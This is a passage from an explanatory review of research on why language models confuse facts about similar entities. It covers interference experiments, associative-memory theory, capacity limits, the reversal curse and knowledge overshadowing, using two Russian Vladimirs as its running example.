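Nearly all the errors were either missing answers or values that belonged to the right category at another time. Fewer than one in a hundred were values from another category, the kind of error most like conflation.

But the design makes that error easy to avoid. Each category has its own kind of value, so a model can tell that "harpsichord" isn't a landform without remembering anything about the text. Conflation could be much more common in a text that gives the addresses of two poets, because either address could belong to either man.

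Wang and Sun found that models increasingly invented values at the highest loads, whereas Chattaraj and Raj found that invented values made up less than 1 per cent of errors. Wang and Sun also found that larger models resisted proactive interference better. Chattaraj and Raj found no clear effect of size, and suggest that this is because they tested more models that use only some of their parameters for each token.

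Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025) came closer to testing conflation in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*. Their models read a list of sentences, each placing a person in a location, and then answered yes-or-no questions about who was where. Some questions used pairs from the list, and others recombined its people and places. As the researchers increased the number of facts that shared a person or location, the models still recognised almost all the true pairs but accepted more of the false ones.

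Cao and colleagues attribute this mainly to familiarity, since both halves of a false pair appear in the text, just not together. A model might therefore agree that Bukovsky was in a place where the text puts only Mayakovsky. These results don't measure how often a model would name the wrong place when asked an open question, since it may agree with a false pairing that it wouldn't produce unprompted.

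### When the right answer is still available

A model may give the wrong entity's fact even when its internal vectors still contain the right one. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) gave small models texts in which, for example, KEY1 is "apple" and KEY2 is "banana". After filler text containing decoys, the model had to give the value of KEY1. They distinguished answers that chose the wrong word from a set of about 50 candidates from answers outside that set.

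| Model | Filler length in tokens | Correct answers | Share of errors that were wrong candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 256 | 10.7% | 65.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 256 | 27.6% | 59.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 256 | 99.5% | 100% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2,048 | 38.5% | 98.2% |

Gemma's 100 per cent is based on only about four errors in 800 trials. Not every wrong candidate is a conflation, because the set contained 48 words besides the values of the two keys.

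The researchers then trained a probe on the final layer of Qwen2.5-3B, using only trials in which the model had chosen the wrong candidate. With 256 tokens of filler, the probe identified the right answer in 74 per cent of these trials, compared with about 2 per cent for guessing. With 512 tokens, the model got every question wrong and the probe's accuracy fell to 39 per cent. The final layer therefore often still contained information about the right answer, but this information became harder to decode as the filler grew longer.

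With 1,024 tokens of filler, restating the correct pair every 128 tokens raised Qwen2.5-3B's score from 0 to 399 correct answers out of 400. This remedy requires knowing the correct pair in advance, and it puts the answer much closer to the question. The result shows that the model can retrieve a pair over a short distance, but not that the original pair was still available to it after 1,024 tokens.

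*Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (Gong, 2026) examines why available information goes unused. It uses the N-back test, in which a model reads a stream of letters and decides whether each one matches the letter N places earlier. When N was 2, the 15 models tested wrongly reported a match for a median of 79 per cent of letters that matched a letter next to the correct one, compared with only 4 per cent of other non-matching letters.

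Such errors may occur because attention goes to the wrong letter, or because information about other letters distorts the decision even when attention goes to the right one. When models missed a true match, the most important attention heads had focused on the wrong place in only 7 to 16 per cent of cases. So the models had usually attended to the right letter but not used it correctly.

In false matches, by contrast, a neighbouring position received more attention than the right one 91 to 96 per cent of the time. Yet when N was 2, a probe of the model's vectors could identify 95 per cent of these errors as matches in the wrong place.

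Gong then tested both explanations by changing the models' internal computations. Removing half of the information about the other letters' identities improved performance in 42 of 43 combinations of model and N. The median gain in d′, a measure of how well the model separates matches from non-matches, was 0.60, compared with at most 0.05 from sharpening the attention of the main heads. The experimenter has to know the right letter to remove this information, so the method can test the cause but isn't a practical fix.

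In *Human-like Working Memory Interference in Large Language Models*, Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues (2026) had already found that models represent several remembered items in an entangled form, and that suppressing information about the items' content improves performance. Both studies suggest that competing information can make a model answer incorrectly even when it has access to the right item.

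The N-back test uses letters and positions instead of people and facts, so its results may not carry over to named entities. The false matches are the closest parallel to giving Alice's city as Bob's, and in those cases attention usually went to the wrong item. A model that confuses two people may therefore be attending to the wrong part of the text, even though its vectors contain enough information to correct the mistake.

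### One word that belongs to two people

A model can make errors with only two people if a sentence links both of them to the same word. *Slot Machines* studied this problem by first testing how much a single token's vector contains about different people. The researchers gave Qwen3-32B 10,000 texts, each with four sentences about each of eight people. Each person's description implied one of 15 traits, such as patience. The researchers saved the residual stream at every full stop in layer 45 of 64 and trained a probe on it to identify the trait of each person described so far.

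An ordinary linear probe assumes that the model always represents a trait in the same way. But the vector for "this person is patient" might differ from the vector for "the previous person was patient". The researchers therefore built a multi-slot probe, which combines four classifiers:

probabilities for person e = softmax(α₁z₁ + α₂z₂ + α₃z₃ + α₄z₄)

Each z is one classifier's set of scores for the 15 traits. The weights α add up to one and set how much each classifier counts. The probe calculates the weights from the vector at the full stop, separately for each person, so it can use one classifier for Alice and another for Bob at the same token.

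The probe was right 29.7 per cent of the time with one classifier, 47.0 per cent with two and 56.3 per cent with four, compared with 6.7 per cent for guessing. One classifier specialised in the person the text was describing, and another in the previous person. The researchers call the information read by the first the "current-entity slot" and that read by the second the "prior-entity slot". The classifiers' weights had a correlation of 0.11, so the two slots use nearly orthogonal directions.

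The probe identified the current person's trait almost perfectly and the previous person's trait well. It did much worse on people further back, except for the first person in the text. So in a text that describes Alice and then Bob, the vectors at Bob's tokens contain both Alice's trait and Bob's, which could lead the model to attribute Alice's trait to Bob.

To find out when the model uses the prior-entity slot, the researchers changed the information about Alice at Bob's tokens. In most tests they patched in vectors from another text, but for the question about opposite traits they added a vector for a different trait.

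| Question | Effect of changing the information about Alice at Bob's tokens |
|---|---|
| Who came after Alice? | The answer shifted towards another person |
| Do any neighbouring characters have opposite traits? | The model became more likely to report a conflict |
| Is anyone tall? | Almost none |
| What is the tall character's name? | Almost none |

The model used the prior-entity slot to relate neighbouring people. To answer direct questions about who had a trait, it relied instead on the vectors at the person's own tokens. Keeping the two slots separate may help prevent the model from assigning Alice's trait to Bob, although the researchers did not test whether errors increase when the slots overlap.

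This arrangement has a weakness when two people share an object, as in "Alice prepares, and Bob consumes food". The vector at "food" has to link the food to Alice as its preparer and to Bob as its consumer. In the test, a second sentence reversed the roles for drinks, and the model then had to complete a statement such as "Bob is the one who prepares", where the right answer is "drinks".

Guessing between the two objects would be right half the time. A model that recorded only one link for each object and guessed the other could reach 75 per cent. Qwen3-32B scored barely above 50 per cent, and larger models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3 70B, also made frequent errors. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro were the most accurate and consistent, ahead of the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

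Most models were almost perfect when the text stated each fact in its own sentence. They also did much better with "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob", where the model can store one link at each name. These comparisons suggest that the difficulty comes from having to store two links at one word. But the original construction is unusual in everyday prose, so models may do worse on it partly because they saw few examples in training.

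It is not known how Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro succeed. They may store both links at "food" or spread them over neighbouring tokens, such as the full stop. The test required an immediate answer. A model that can reason in writing first could split the sentence into separate statements and avoid the problem.

### Do similar names make these errors more likely?

The load tests use different words as names, while the interference tests assign many values to the same name. Researchers have hardly tested names that partly overlap, like those of the two Vladimirs.

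*Shifting Mechanisms* (2026), which compares ways of encoding position in a model, includes a test that directly varies how similar the entities are. The researchers hide four keys in a long text made up of essays and give each key its own seven-digit number. The model has to return the number for one of the keys. Each key is four words joined by hyphens, and the four keys share zero, one, two or three words. Because the format stays the same, a fall in accuracy as the keys share more words would be good evidence that similarity causes errors.

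The scoring, however, only checks whether the right number appears in the model's output. A model that gives a similar key's number scores the same as one that gives no number, so a lower score would not by itself show conflation. Words joined by hyphens are also only a rough stand-in for surnames such as Mayakovsky and Bukovsky, which a model may split into meaningless fragments.

Other experiments include similar names but don't vary how similar they are. Karim and colleagues used the names KEY1 and KEY2, which differ by one character, and small models often chose a wrong candidate when asked about one of them. But the names were the same throughout the task, so the results can't show whether less similar names would have reduced the errors. *In-context superposition*, by Xiong and colleagues, is about interference between remembered items, but its main findings concern memory load, recency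 and the statistics of the items, not the resemblance between names.

Researchers have also done little work on similar attributes. In both studies of repeated updates, the competing values within each category are of the same kind, such as types of art. To measure the effect of this similarity, researchers would have to compare these values with equally long lists of unrelated ones.

Ravulapalli and Chadha checked whether a model's wrong answers tended to come from the entity whose internal vector overlapped most with that of the entity in the question. The wrong answers came from that entity no more often than chance would predict. However, the researchers did not choose entities with similar names, so the result may not apply to pairs like Mayakovsky and Bukovsky.

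## Why do stored facts about similar entities interfere?

A memory that looks up facts by matching vectors returns a little of every fact whose key resembles the query, so if two entities have similar keys, each one's facts get mixed into the other's answers. A well-trained memory can still return the right answer for both, but similarity always reduces how much error in the query the memory can tolerate.

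### A memory that returns blends

The simplest version of such a memory is a single matrix, known as an associative memory. Teuvo Kohonen described one of the earliest in 1972, as Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025), in *Key-value memory in the brain*, recount. To store a fact, one multiplies its value vector by its key vector to get a matrix, then adds that matrix to those of all the other facts:

W = Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ

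If every key has length 1, multiplying W by the key of entity A gives

W k_A = v_A + Σ (kⱼ · k_A) vⱼ, summed over every other fact j

In *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2025) call the first term the signal and the rest noise. Each unwanted value adds noise in proportion to the overlap between its key and k_A, and adds none only if the two keys are orthogonal.

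Suppose, for illustration, that the keys for Mayakovsky and Bukovsky overlap by 0.8 and that the memory holds only their places of death. If the vectors for the two cities are orthogonal and have length 1, Mayakovsky's key returns "Moscow" at strength 1 and "Cambridge" at strength 0.8. The correct answer is still stronger, but by 0.2 instead of the 1 it would be if the keys did not overlap.

Noise from other facts can reverse a lead of that size. Suppose the memory has 1,000 dimensions and also holds 10,000 unrelated facts with random keys and values. Their combined noise shifts the gap between the two cities by a random amount with a standard deviation of about 0.14, which puts "Cambridge" ahead about 8 per cent of the time. With orthogonal keys, the gap would be seven standard deviations wide, and the noise would almost never reverse it.

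The non-linearity in MLP layers reduces interference, but mostly from unrelated entities. In *MLPs are Hebbians*, Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) design an MLP layer that approximately squares each overlap. Squaring reduces the typical overlap between two random keys in 1,000 dimensions from about 0.03 to 0.001, but it reduces an overlap of 0.8 only to 0.64. Zhong and colleagues calculate that ReLU, a simpler non-linear function that sets negative numbers to zero, only halves the noise from random keys, whereas the exponential function in attention reduces it far more.

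### Similar keys do not force an error

Adding up the facts is a crude way to build the matrix. One can instead choose W by least squares, which makes the total squared error between each Wkᵢ and its vᵢ as small as possible. If no key is a weighted sum of the others, this error is zero and the memory returns every value exactly, however similar the keys are. For the two Vladimirs, the least-squares matrix is

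W = v_M (k_M − 0.8k_B)ᵀ / 0.36 + v_B (k_B − 0.8k_M)ᵀ / 0.36

Multiplying it by k_M returns only "Moscow", because k_M − 0.8k_B is orthogonal to k_B. So overlap between keys need not cause errors when the query exactly matches a stored key.

The cost appears when the query is slightly wrong. For any query q, the simple sum gives "Moscow" a lead of (k_M − k_B) · q. The least-squares matrix gives it a lead of five times that amount, so it magnifies errors in the query as much as it magnifies the correct difference. Both matrices switch from "Moscow" to "Cambridge" at the same place, halfway between the two keys. The distance from either key to that point is

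½ √(2 − 2 × overlap)

| Overlap of the two keys | Lead of the right answer, simple sum | Lead of the right answer, least squares | Distance to the halfway point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.07 |

Least squares therefore protects the answer against noise added after the lookup, such as the contributions of other components, but not against a query that has shifted towards the wrong man.

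Random errors in the query rarely cause the model to confuse two entities. In 4,096 dimensions, a random error as long as the key typically moves the query along the line between the two men by only 0.016 of the key's length. Errors that point from one entity towards the other are a greater risk. If attention collected "Vladimir" and a shared surname ending but missed the fragment that differs, the query would land about halfway between the two men.

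Garcia and colleagues showed that this tolerance matters inside a small transformer. In their task, attention had to find one key token among junk tokens and pass it to an MLP layer that stored a fixed set of facts. They measured each fact's margin, which is how far the right value scored above a competing one. The MLP layer alone got every fact right once all the margins were positive, but the whole transformer became reliable only when they were well above zero. Adding more junk tokens raised the maximum error in the queries.

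### More facts than dimensions

A memory with d dimensions has room for only d orthogonal keys. Language models have to store far more facts than that, so their keys must overlap. This is a case of superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions and their directions overlap slightly. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows that the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons if only a few features are active at a time.

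A memory can store more facts when it only has to score the right answer, such as "Moscow", above every other candidate than when it has to reproduce that answer exactly. The noise spreads over all d dimensions, so little of it falls on any one candidate. In *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) proved that with random keys and values, a d × d matrix can store a number of facts roughly proportional to its d² parameters. They proved a similar result for MLP layers, and showed that a one-layer transformer can store its facts in either attention or the MLP layer.

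Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, found the exact limit for a matrix that stores n facts, each with its own value:

d² = 2n ln n

As the memory grows, some matrix almost certainly gets every fact right when d² is above this by any fixed percentage, and almost certainly none does when d² is below it. The formula includes a logarithm because the right answer has to beat the strongest of its n − 1 competitors. Each competitor's score is random with a standard deviation of about √n/d, and the largest of n such scores is about √(2 ln n) times that. Setting this largest score equal to the right answer's score of 1 gives the formula.

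*Factual recall in linear associative memories* (Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard, 2026) independently reaches the same threshold using methods from statistical physics. It also finds that the simple sum can handle only a quarter of the load that the best possible matrix can, where the load is n ln n / d² for n facts and d dimensions. For 1,000 dimensions, the formulas give about 46,500 facts for the best matrix and 13,200 for the sum. The formulas are exact only in the limit of very large memories, and the trained memories in the study stored somewhat more than predicted.

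The best matrix does better by raising each correct score just above the highest competing score, without using capacity on a wider lead. A memory near its limit can thus return every correct answer, but a small error in the query could change many of them. Barnfield and colleagues show that past the limit, the correct answer can remain near the top of the ranking, where later layers might still recover it.

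### Real entities do not have random keys

These theorems assume random keys, which are almost never very similar. Among 10,000 random keys in 1,000 dimensions, even the closest pair would usually overlap by less than 0.2. But the keys for real entities cluster by kind, with poets near poets and cities near cities. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) notes that the inputs to real MLP layers are neither centred nor uniform, contrary to what earlier constructions assumed.

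Some of this structure is harmless. If all keys are stretched along the same few directions, the matrix can undo the stretching, a correction called whitening. Giorlandino and colleagues show that stretching Gaussian keys this way doesn't change the capacity. The overlap that remains after whitening, called the whitened similarity, is a better guide to interference than the raw overlap. Garcia and colleagues prove that any MLP layer can be rewritten as an associative memory that weights its stored examples by whitened similarity, provided the examples vary along every direction the layer uses. This result is an identity, so it holds whatever the layer has learned and is not evidence of how training stored the facts.

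Whitening can't remove a similarity that is peculiar to two entities. Garcia and colleagues capture the effect of such crowding in a formula for the number of parameters that their design needs to store F facts:

parameters ∝ F log F × (key crowding × value crowding × alignment / signal strength)²

Doubling the crowding of the keys quadruples the parameters required. The formula uses the crowding of the most crowded key, so a few entities with very close neighbours can raise the requirement for the whole set. "Alignment" measures whether the facts a query wrongly activates are also the ones whose values are easiest to mistake for the correct value.

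Averages can hide this problem, as an experiment in *TANSAR* (2026) illustrates. The memory held 1,024 facts in 1,024 dimensions, and deleting one fact changed what the memory returned for the others:

| Type of keys | Median change in other facts | Average change in the most similar fact | Average overlap with the most similar key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar in all directions | 1.5% | 7.6% | 0.11 |
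| Semantic | 1.8% | 16.1% | 0.38 |
| Semantic, centred | 1.2% | 18.4% | 0.35 |

The semantic keys had a mean overlap of only 0.047, yet each deletion disturbed the nearest neighbour about nine times as much as it did a typical fact. Centring the keys by subtracting their average reduced the disturbance to a typical fact but not to the nearest neighbour. *A Geometry-Based Capacity Theory for Finite-Feature Associative Memory* (2026) raises the same concern about medical images, where adjacent slices of a scan can interfere even in a memory with many dimensions.

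### Interference during training

A language model has no access to the least-squares formula. It has to find good weights through many small corrections, and similar entities interfere with those too. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, a different Wang and Sun from the pair who tested proactive interference, derive the effect for one MLP layer. Let α and β be the neuron activations that two names produce, and a and b the layer's resulting outputs. If both names occur in a training step with learning rate η and loss L, the first output changes by

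Δa = −η (α · α) ∂L/∂a − η (α · β) ∂L/∂b

The first term corrects the output for a. The second term also applies b's correction to a, in proportion to the overlap between their activations. If both activations have length 1 and their overlap is 0.8, a step that moves Bukovsky's output one unit towards "Cambridge" also moves Mayakovsky's output 0.8 units towards it.

Later training steps can repair this, but slowly. If a linear memory trains equally on both men to reduce squared error, the error in what their outputs have in common shrinks at a rate proportional to 1 + 0.8, and the error in the difference between their outputs shrinks at a rate proportional to 1 − 0.8. The memory therefore learns the common part nine times as fast as the difference. If one man appears rarely in the training data, the memory may never fully learn the difference.

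Nichani and colleagues found that a simplified attention model went through an even less specific stage early in training, when it predicted answers from the relation, regardless of the subject. They call this the "hallucination" stage. A wrong answer about Bukovsky at this stage would be a guess based on the relation rather than confusion with a similar entity.

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) has the closest test with realistic names. The researchers taught a model which country each invented place was in, using between a thousand and a million new facts. Some places had names recombined from real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model forgot more of its existing knowledge as the number of new facts grew, but only when the new names resembled real ones. In the last layer,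 the recombined names had an average cosine similarity of 0.71 to real cities, compared with 0.45 for the identifiers.

This is good evidence that resemblance makes new facts more disruptive. However, the researchers measured how much accuracy fell on other facts, not whether the model now placed Bergamo in Bergadena's country. Random identifiers also don't look like names, so the model may process them differently for reasons other than the lack of similar names.

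### Do larger models avoid the problem?

Larger models retain rare material better. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) finds that factual recall improves with model size and with how often a topic appears. It also cites an earlier estimate that models can store about two bits of knowledge per parameter.

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, argue that larger models learn more partly because of reduced interference. They trained models with between 4 million and 4 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with examples of two artificial tasks, modular addition and comparing tokens. Only the larger models learned the tasks when the examples were rare. Smaller models made some progress whenever examples appeared, then lost it as training on other text overwrote the same weights. Models also learned less well when the same number of examples came in widely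 spaced batches, as expected if they forgot between batches.

The researchers then compared the direction of the weight changes that would help with one task to the direction of the weight changes that ordinary text produced. In a 20-million-parameter model, the cosine similarity averaged 0.10 but varied widely from batch to batch. In a 1-billion-parameter model, it was close to zero.

Both tasks follow general rules, so the experiment didn't test facts about individual entities, and the interference it measured came from unrelated text. Adding dimensions makes unrelated material nearly orthogonal, but it doesn't necessarily separate two names that share most of their tokens. Larger models may therefore improve less on the two Vladimirs than on rare facts in general.

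### The reversal curse as a binding problem

A model that learns "Tom Smith's wife is Mary Stone" often can't name Mary Stone's husband, a failure called the reversal curse. Wang and Sun attribute it to two problems in how models represent entities. One is inconsistency, where a model represents Mary Stone differently when her name is in the input than when it predicts her name, and so fails to connect the facts it has learned about her. The other is entanglement, the mixing of updates described above. Only entanglement resembles conflation, because it can partly merge two entities into one.

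To test this explanation, they trained small transformers on invented facts with six pairs of opposite relations. The training data stated each fact in both directions for one group of entities, so the models could learn the rule, but in only one direction for another group. The test asked for the second group's missing direction.

In the first version, each entity was a single unit with its own trainable vector and no name. The models did well, with a mean reciprocal rank between 0.81 and 0.975. This measure is 1 when the right answer always comes first and 0.5 when it always comes second. Wang and Sun then gave each entity a two-token name, like a first name and a surname, with ten entities sharing each token.

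| Design | Result on reversed questions |
|---|---|
| One vector for each entity, no names | High performance |
| Standard transformer with two-token names | 0.0% correct |
| Model predicts the next entity's vector instead of its name | Substantial success, but worse in deeper models |
| The same, with a wider network | Slightly better |
| The same, with a memory layer that separates the names | Much better |
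| Standard transformer with the memory layer | Fails |

Predicting vectors addresses inconsistency because the model has to produce the same vector for an entity that its lower layers compute when they read the name. Wang and Sun based this design on the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). The memory layer addresses entanglement by activating only a few of its many units for each name. It had almost the same number of parameters as the wider network's layers, so extra capacity doesn't explain its advantage. But it helped only when combined with vector prediction, which suggests that inconsistency is the main obstacle.

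The most relevant result for similar names comes from Wang and Sun, who varied how many entities shared each token. With vector prediction but no memory layer, performance fell sharply as more entities shared a token, and in deeper models 20 entities per token were enough to bring it close to zero. This is direct evidence that overlapping names can disrupt what a network learns about the entities, but not that the network conflates them, because Wang and Sun scored the rank of the right answer and didn't report whether the wrong answers tended to be people with a name in common.

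The remedy also depends on knowing that each name belongs to exactly one entity. Wang and Sun point out that the remedy would hinder learning when one entity has several names. It would also cause problems for namesakes, because the two Dick Hanleys would get the same vector.

Other work shows that there is more than one way to reduce the reversal curse. In *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that models trained from scratch on networks of related facts could infer unseen reverse facts. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) reduces the curse by changing the training data. But a model that can answer reversed questions may still not have a single representation of each fact. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026), models that learned to answer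 such questions by predicting masked words still seemed to store the two directions as separate entries.

### Similarity that comes from shared facts

In the memory described so far, an entity's vector is an address for facts stored elsewhere. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the vector can contain the facts. In this account, training makes each entity's vector a sum of its attributes' vectors, and the MLP layer selects the attribute needed to answer the question.

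On this account, two entities can be very similar without interfering. Suppose each vector is the sum of ten orthogonal attributes of equal length, and two poets share eight of them. Their vectors overlap by 0.8, as in the first example, but selecting the place of death from one poet's vector returns only that poet's city. The overlap adds no noise, though the closeness of the vectors still limits how much noise the model can tolerate.

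Ravfogel and colleagues tested the account by training one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects. With 16 relations, a model that could adjust its subject vectors needed 128 dimensions to learn every fact, while a model with fixed random vectors needed 512. They then froze a trained model and replaced its subject vectors with new ones that encoded different facts. The model answered a substantial share of the new questions without further training, so its MLP layer had learned a general way to select attributes.

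When the models had too few dimensions, between 78 and 84 per cent of their errors were attributes of the right subject but for the wrong relation. Far fewer were attributes of similar subjects. This doesn't settle how often a language model would confuse Mayakovsky and Bukovsky, because the models learned random facts about single-token subjects, which have neither shared biographies nor similar names.

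We also don't know how closely real models follow this account. Ravfogel and colleagues could read many attributes from the vectors at the ends of real names in five language models, but this evidence is only correlational. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) reports that networks tend to learn such structured vectors even when a plain lookup would fit the training data equally well. A model could easily use both methods, with early layers looking up attributes by name and later layers selecting among them.

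### What overlap is good for

A memory whose keys never overlapped could not use facts about one entity to make a guess about another. Gershman and colleagues note that a memory that always returns the single best match is sensitive to small errors in the query, and that perfect matching is not the goal when a memory must handle new inputs. A model should recognise "Mayakovskiy" as the poet despite the extra letter, which requires similar names to have similar effects.

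The blending that causes interference can also produce sensible guesses, because attributes that similar entities share add up while those that differ stay weak. Suppose an unfamiliar Russian poet's key overlaps by 0.6 with the key of each of three poets the model has stored facts about. All three spoke Russian but died in different cities. The simple sum returns "Russian" at strength 1.8 and each city at only 0.6.

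Overlap can help with known facts for the same reason. If the memory stores both Vladimirs' native language, querying it for either man returns "Russian" with strength 1.8 instead of 1. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) calls this constructive interference and finds that networks with too few dimensions can use it by grouping related features. The clusters that break the assumptions of the capacity theorems may therefore exist because they reduce the model's errors overall. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) cautions that perfectly separate representations of entities may not always be desirable.

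The same sum gives the wrong answer when an entity is an exception among similar entities. Suppose Bukovsky's key has an overlap of 0.8 with Mayakovsky's and 0.4 with the key of another writer who died in Moscow. The simple sum then returns "Cambridge" with a weight of 1 and "Moscow" with a weight of 1.2. Neither overlap alone would cause the error, so the error would be partly a conflation with Mayakovsky and partly a generalisation about Russian writers.

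Ideally, the two men's keys would be similar for questions about language and distinct for questions about where they died. This requires the neurons and attention heads that read the surname's vector to use different parts of it for different relations.

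## Why does a well-known entity displace an obscure one?

When two entities have overlapping keys, each one's facts mix into the other's answers in the same proportion, but a difference in frequency can make the errors one-sided. Suppose that training adds Mayakovsky's place of death to a simple associative memory m times and Bukovsky's n times, and that their keys overlap by 0.8. A query for Bukovsky returns "Cambridge" at strength n and "Moscow" at strength 0.8m, so "Moscow" becomes the stronger answer once Mayakovsky's fact is more than 1.25 times as common. A query for Mayakovsky then still returns the correct answer, because "Moscow" has strength m and "Cambridge" only 0.8n. Language models don't learn by simple addition, but controlled training runs have produced a similar asymmetry.

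### Knowledge overshadowing

*The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies pairs of true statements that share most of their words but have different answers, such as "Happy New Year" and "Happy Groundhog Day". If a model completes "Happy Groundhog" with "Year", it has used the answer from the more common statement. The paper calls this knowledge overshadowing, and it can occur even when the training data contains no errors.

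They measured it with a ratio:

R = (rate of the common answer on the rarer prompt) / (rate of the common answer on its own prompt)

If a model answers "Moscow" to 90 per cent of questions about Mayakovsky's death and 45 per cent of those about Bukovsky's, R is 0.5. The researchers tested how R depends on three quantities:

- Relative popularity, P, is the number of training statements of the common kind divided by the number of the rarer kind.
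- Relative length, L, is the number of tokens in the prompt divided by the number that set it apart from the other prompt.
- Model size, S, is the number of parameters.

To control these quantities, they trained models from scratch on sequences of randomly chosen tokens and varied one quantity at a time. P went from 2 to 100, L from 1 to 100, and the models from 160 million to 13 billion parameters. R rose in proportion to the logarithm of each. For popularity, the fitted law is

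R = α log(P / P₀)

where α and P₀ are constants. The laws for L and S have the same form. Each doubling of P therefore adds the same amount to R. This can't go on indefinitely, because a rate has a maximum, and three separate fits don't show how the quantities combine.

The law for length also applies to similar names. "Vladimir Bukovsky died in the city of" might have eight tokens, only one of which distinguishes it from the question about Mayakovsky, so L would be 8. A wordier question would raise L without identifying Bukovsky any better. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a short prompt put a dead cat in Schrödinger's box, and GPT-4o gave a 0 per cent chance of finding it alive. When a longer description of the box surrounded the word "dead", the model answered 50 per cent, as in the famous version with a live cat. DeepSeek-V3, asked who wrote a paper called *Scaling Laws vs Model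 Architectures*, named Kaplan, an author of a better-known paper on scaling laws. These are single examples, but in the second the model clearly gave a famous entity's attribute to an obscure one.

Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned existing models on invented facts in ordinary language, setting the frequency of each fact themselves, and used the law to predict the models' errors. The predictions had an average relative error of 8.0 per cent, so for a true error rate of 50 per cent they would typically be off by about 4 percentage points. In OLMo, a model whose original training data is public, they also found that more frequent knowledge tended to overshadow less frequent knowledge. But they consider it an open problem to measure precisely how popular a real-world fact is, so little can be inferred from the 8 per cent figure about how well the law would predict mistakes about real people.

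The finding on size is surprising, since larger models generally recall rare facts better. Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger models compress their training data more efficiently, which merges rare statements into common patterns. Both effects could occur in the same model. It might recall more facts about Bukovsky than a smaller model does, yet be more likely to confuse him with Mayakovsky where its recall is weak.

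Their remedy, CoDA, works while the model is choosing its answer and requires no further training. It hides parts of the prompt in turn to find a part that the model is neglecting, then favours answers that depend on that part:

new score = log(probability with the full prompt) − log(probability with the part hidden)

Suppose a model gives "Moscow" a probability of 0.4 and "Cambridge" 0.2 when it sees the full question about Bukovsky, but 0.5 and 0.02 when the distinctive part of his surname is hidden. The new scores are −0.2 for "Moscow" and 2.3 for "Cambridge", so "Cambridge" ranks first. To avoid promoting very unlikely words, CoDA considers only tokens with at least a hundredth of the top token's probability.

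On the synthetic overshadowing test, CoDA raised the share of correct answers from 20.8 to 46.8 per cent for Llama 2 7B and from 21.6 to 49.5 per cent for Mistral 7B. More than half were still wrong, and the method helped less as P and L increased. CoDA can bring out a fact that the model holds weakly, but it cannot supply the place where Bukovsky died if the model never learned it.

### Are wrong answers usually popular ones?

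*Popular but Wrong* (Ni, Bi et al., 2025) covers questions about the directors of films, the performers of songs and the birthplaces of basketball players. An entity's popularity is measured by the number of Wikipedia language editions that have an article on it. GPT-3.5's wrong answers were more popular than the correct ones in about 40 to 70 per cent of cases, depending on the subject. In 20 to 40 per cent of cases, the wrong answer appeared with the entity in the question in more Wikipedia documents than the correct answer did. For example, a model might name a film's producer instead of its director.

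These ranges look like strong evidence for a pull towards fame, but the medians give a more mixed picture:

| GPT-3.5's wrong answers | Film directors | Song performers | Players' birthplaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median popularity of the correct answer | 21 | 31.5 | 75 |
| Median popularity of the answer given | 5 | 39 | 186 |
| Distinct answers as a share of wrong answers | 79% | 82% | 13% |

GPT-3.5 seems to have fallen back on a small set of well-known cities for birthplaces, but for films the typical wrong director was much less popular than the right one. Some of the percentages may still be higher than chance, since most directors are obscure and a random wrong name would seldom be more popular than the right one. But the evidence for a general preference for famous answers is much weaker than the highest percentages suggest.

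Ni and colleagues also measured only the popularity of the answer, so their method doesn't show whether a wrong answer was a fact about a better-known entity.

Popularity did affect GPT-3.5's confidence. For films and songs, the model assigned higher probability to wrong answers that often appeared alongside the question's entity, with partial correlations of 0.50 and 0.66. For birthplaces the correlation was only 0.04, perhaps because players and cities rarely appear together. Using popularity to correct the confidence of six models reduced their average confidence in wrong answers from 0.765 to 0.254.

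In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between two similar scientists. Each question gave a description that fitted both, plus a fact that ruled one of them out. On 2,925 such questions, error rates ranged from 2.5 to 37.2 per cent across eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models. In many of the errors, the model failed to apply facts that it got right when asked about them separately.

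One example from Hu and colleagues describes a physicist who did not formulate special relativity and gives Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi as the possible answers. The description rules out Einstein, but a model may choose him anyway because relativity and Einstein appear together so often. Hu and colleagues argue that a model's tendency to choose the wrong answer depends both on how often the training data mentions an entity and on how often it links that entity to a particular fact. For the two Vladimirs, it would therefore matter how many texts connect Mayakovsky's death with Moscow, as well as how many mention him at all.

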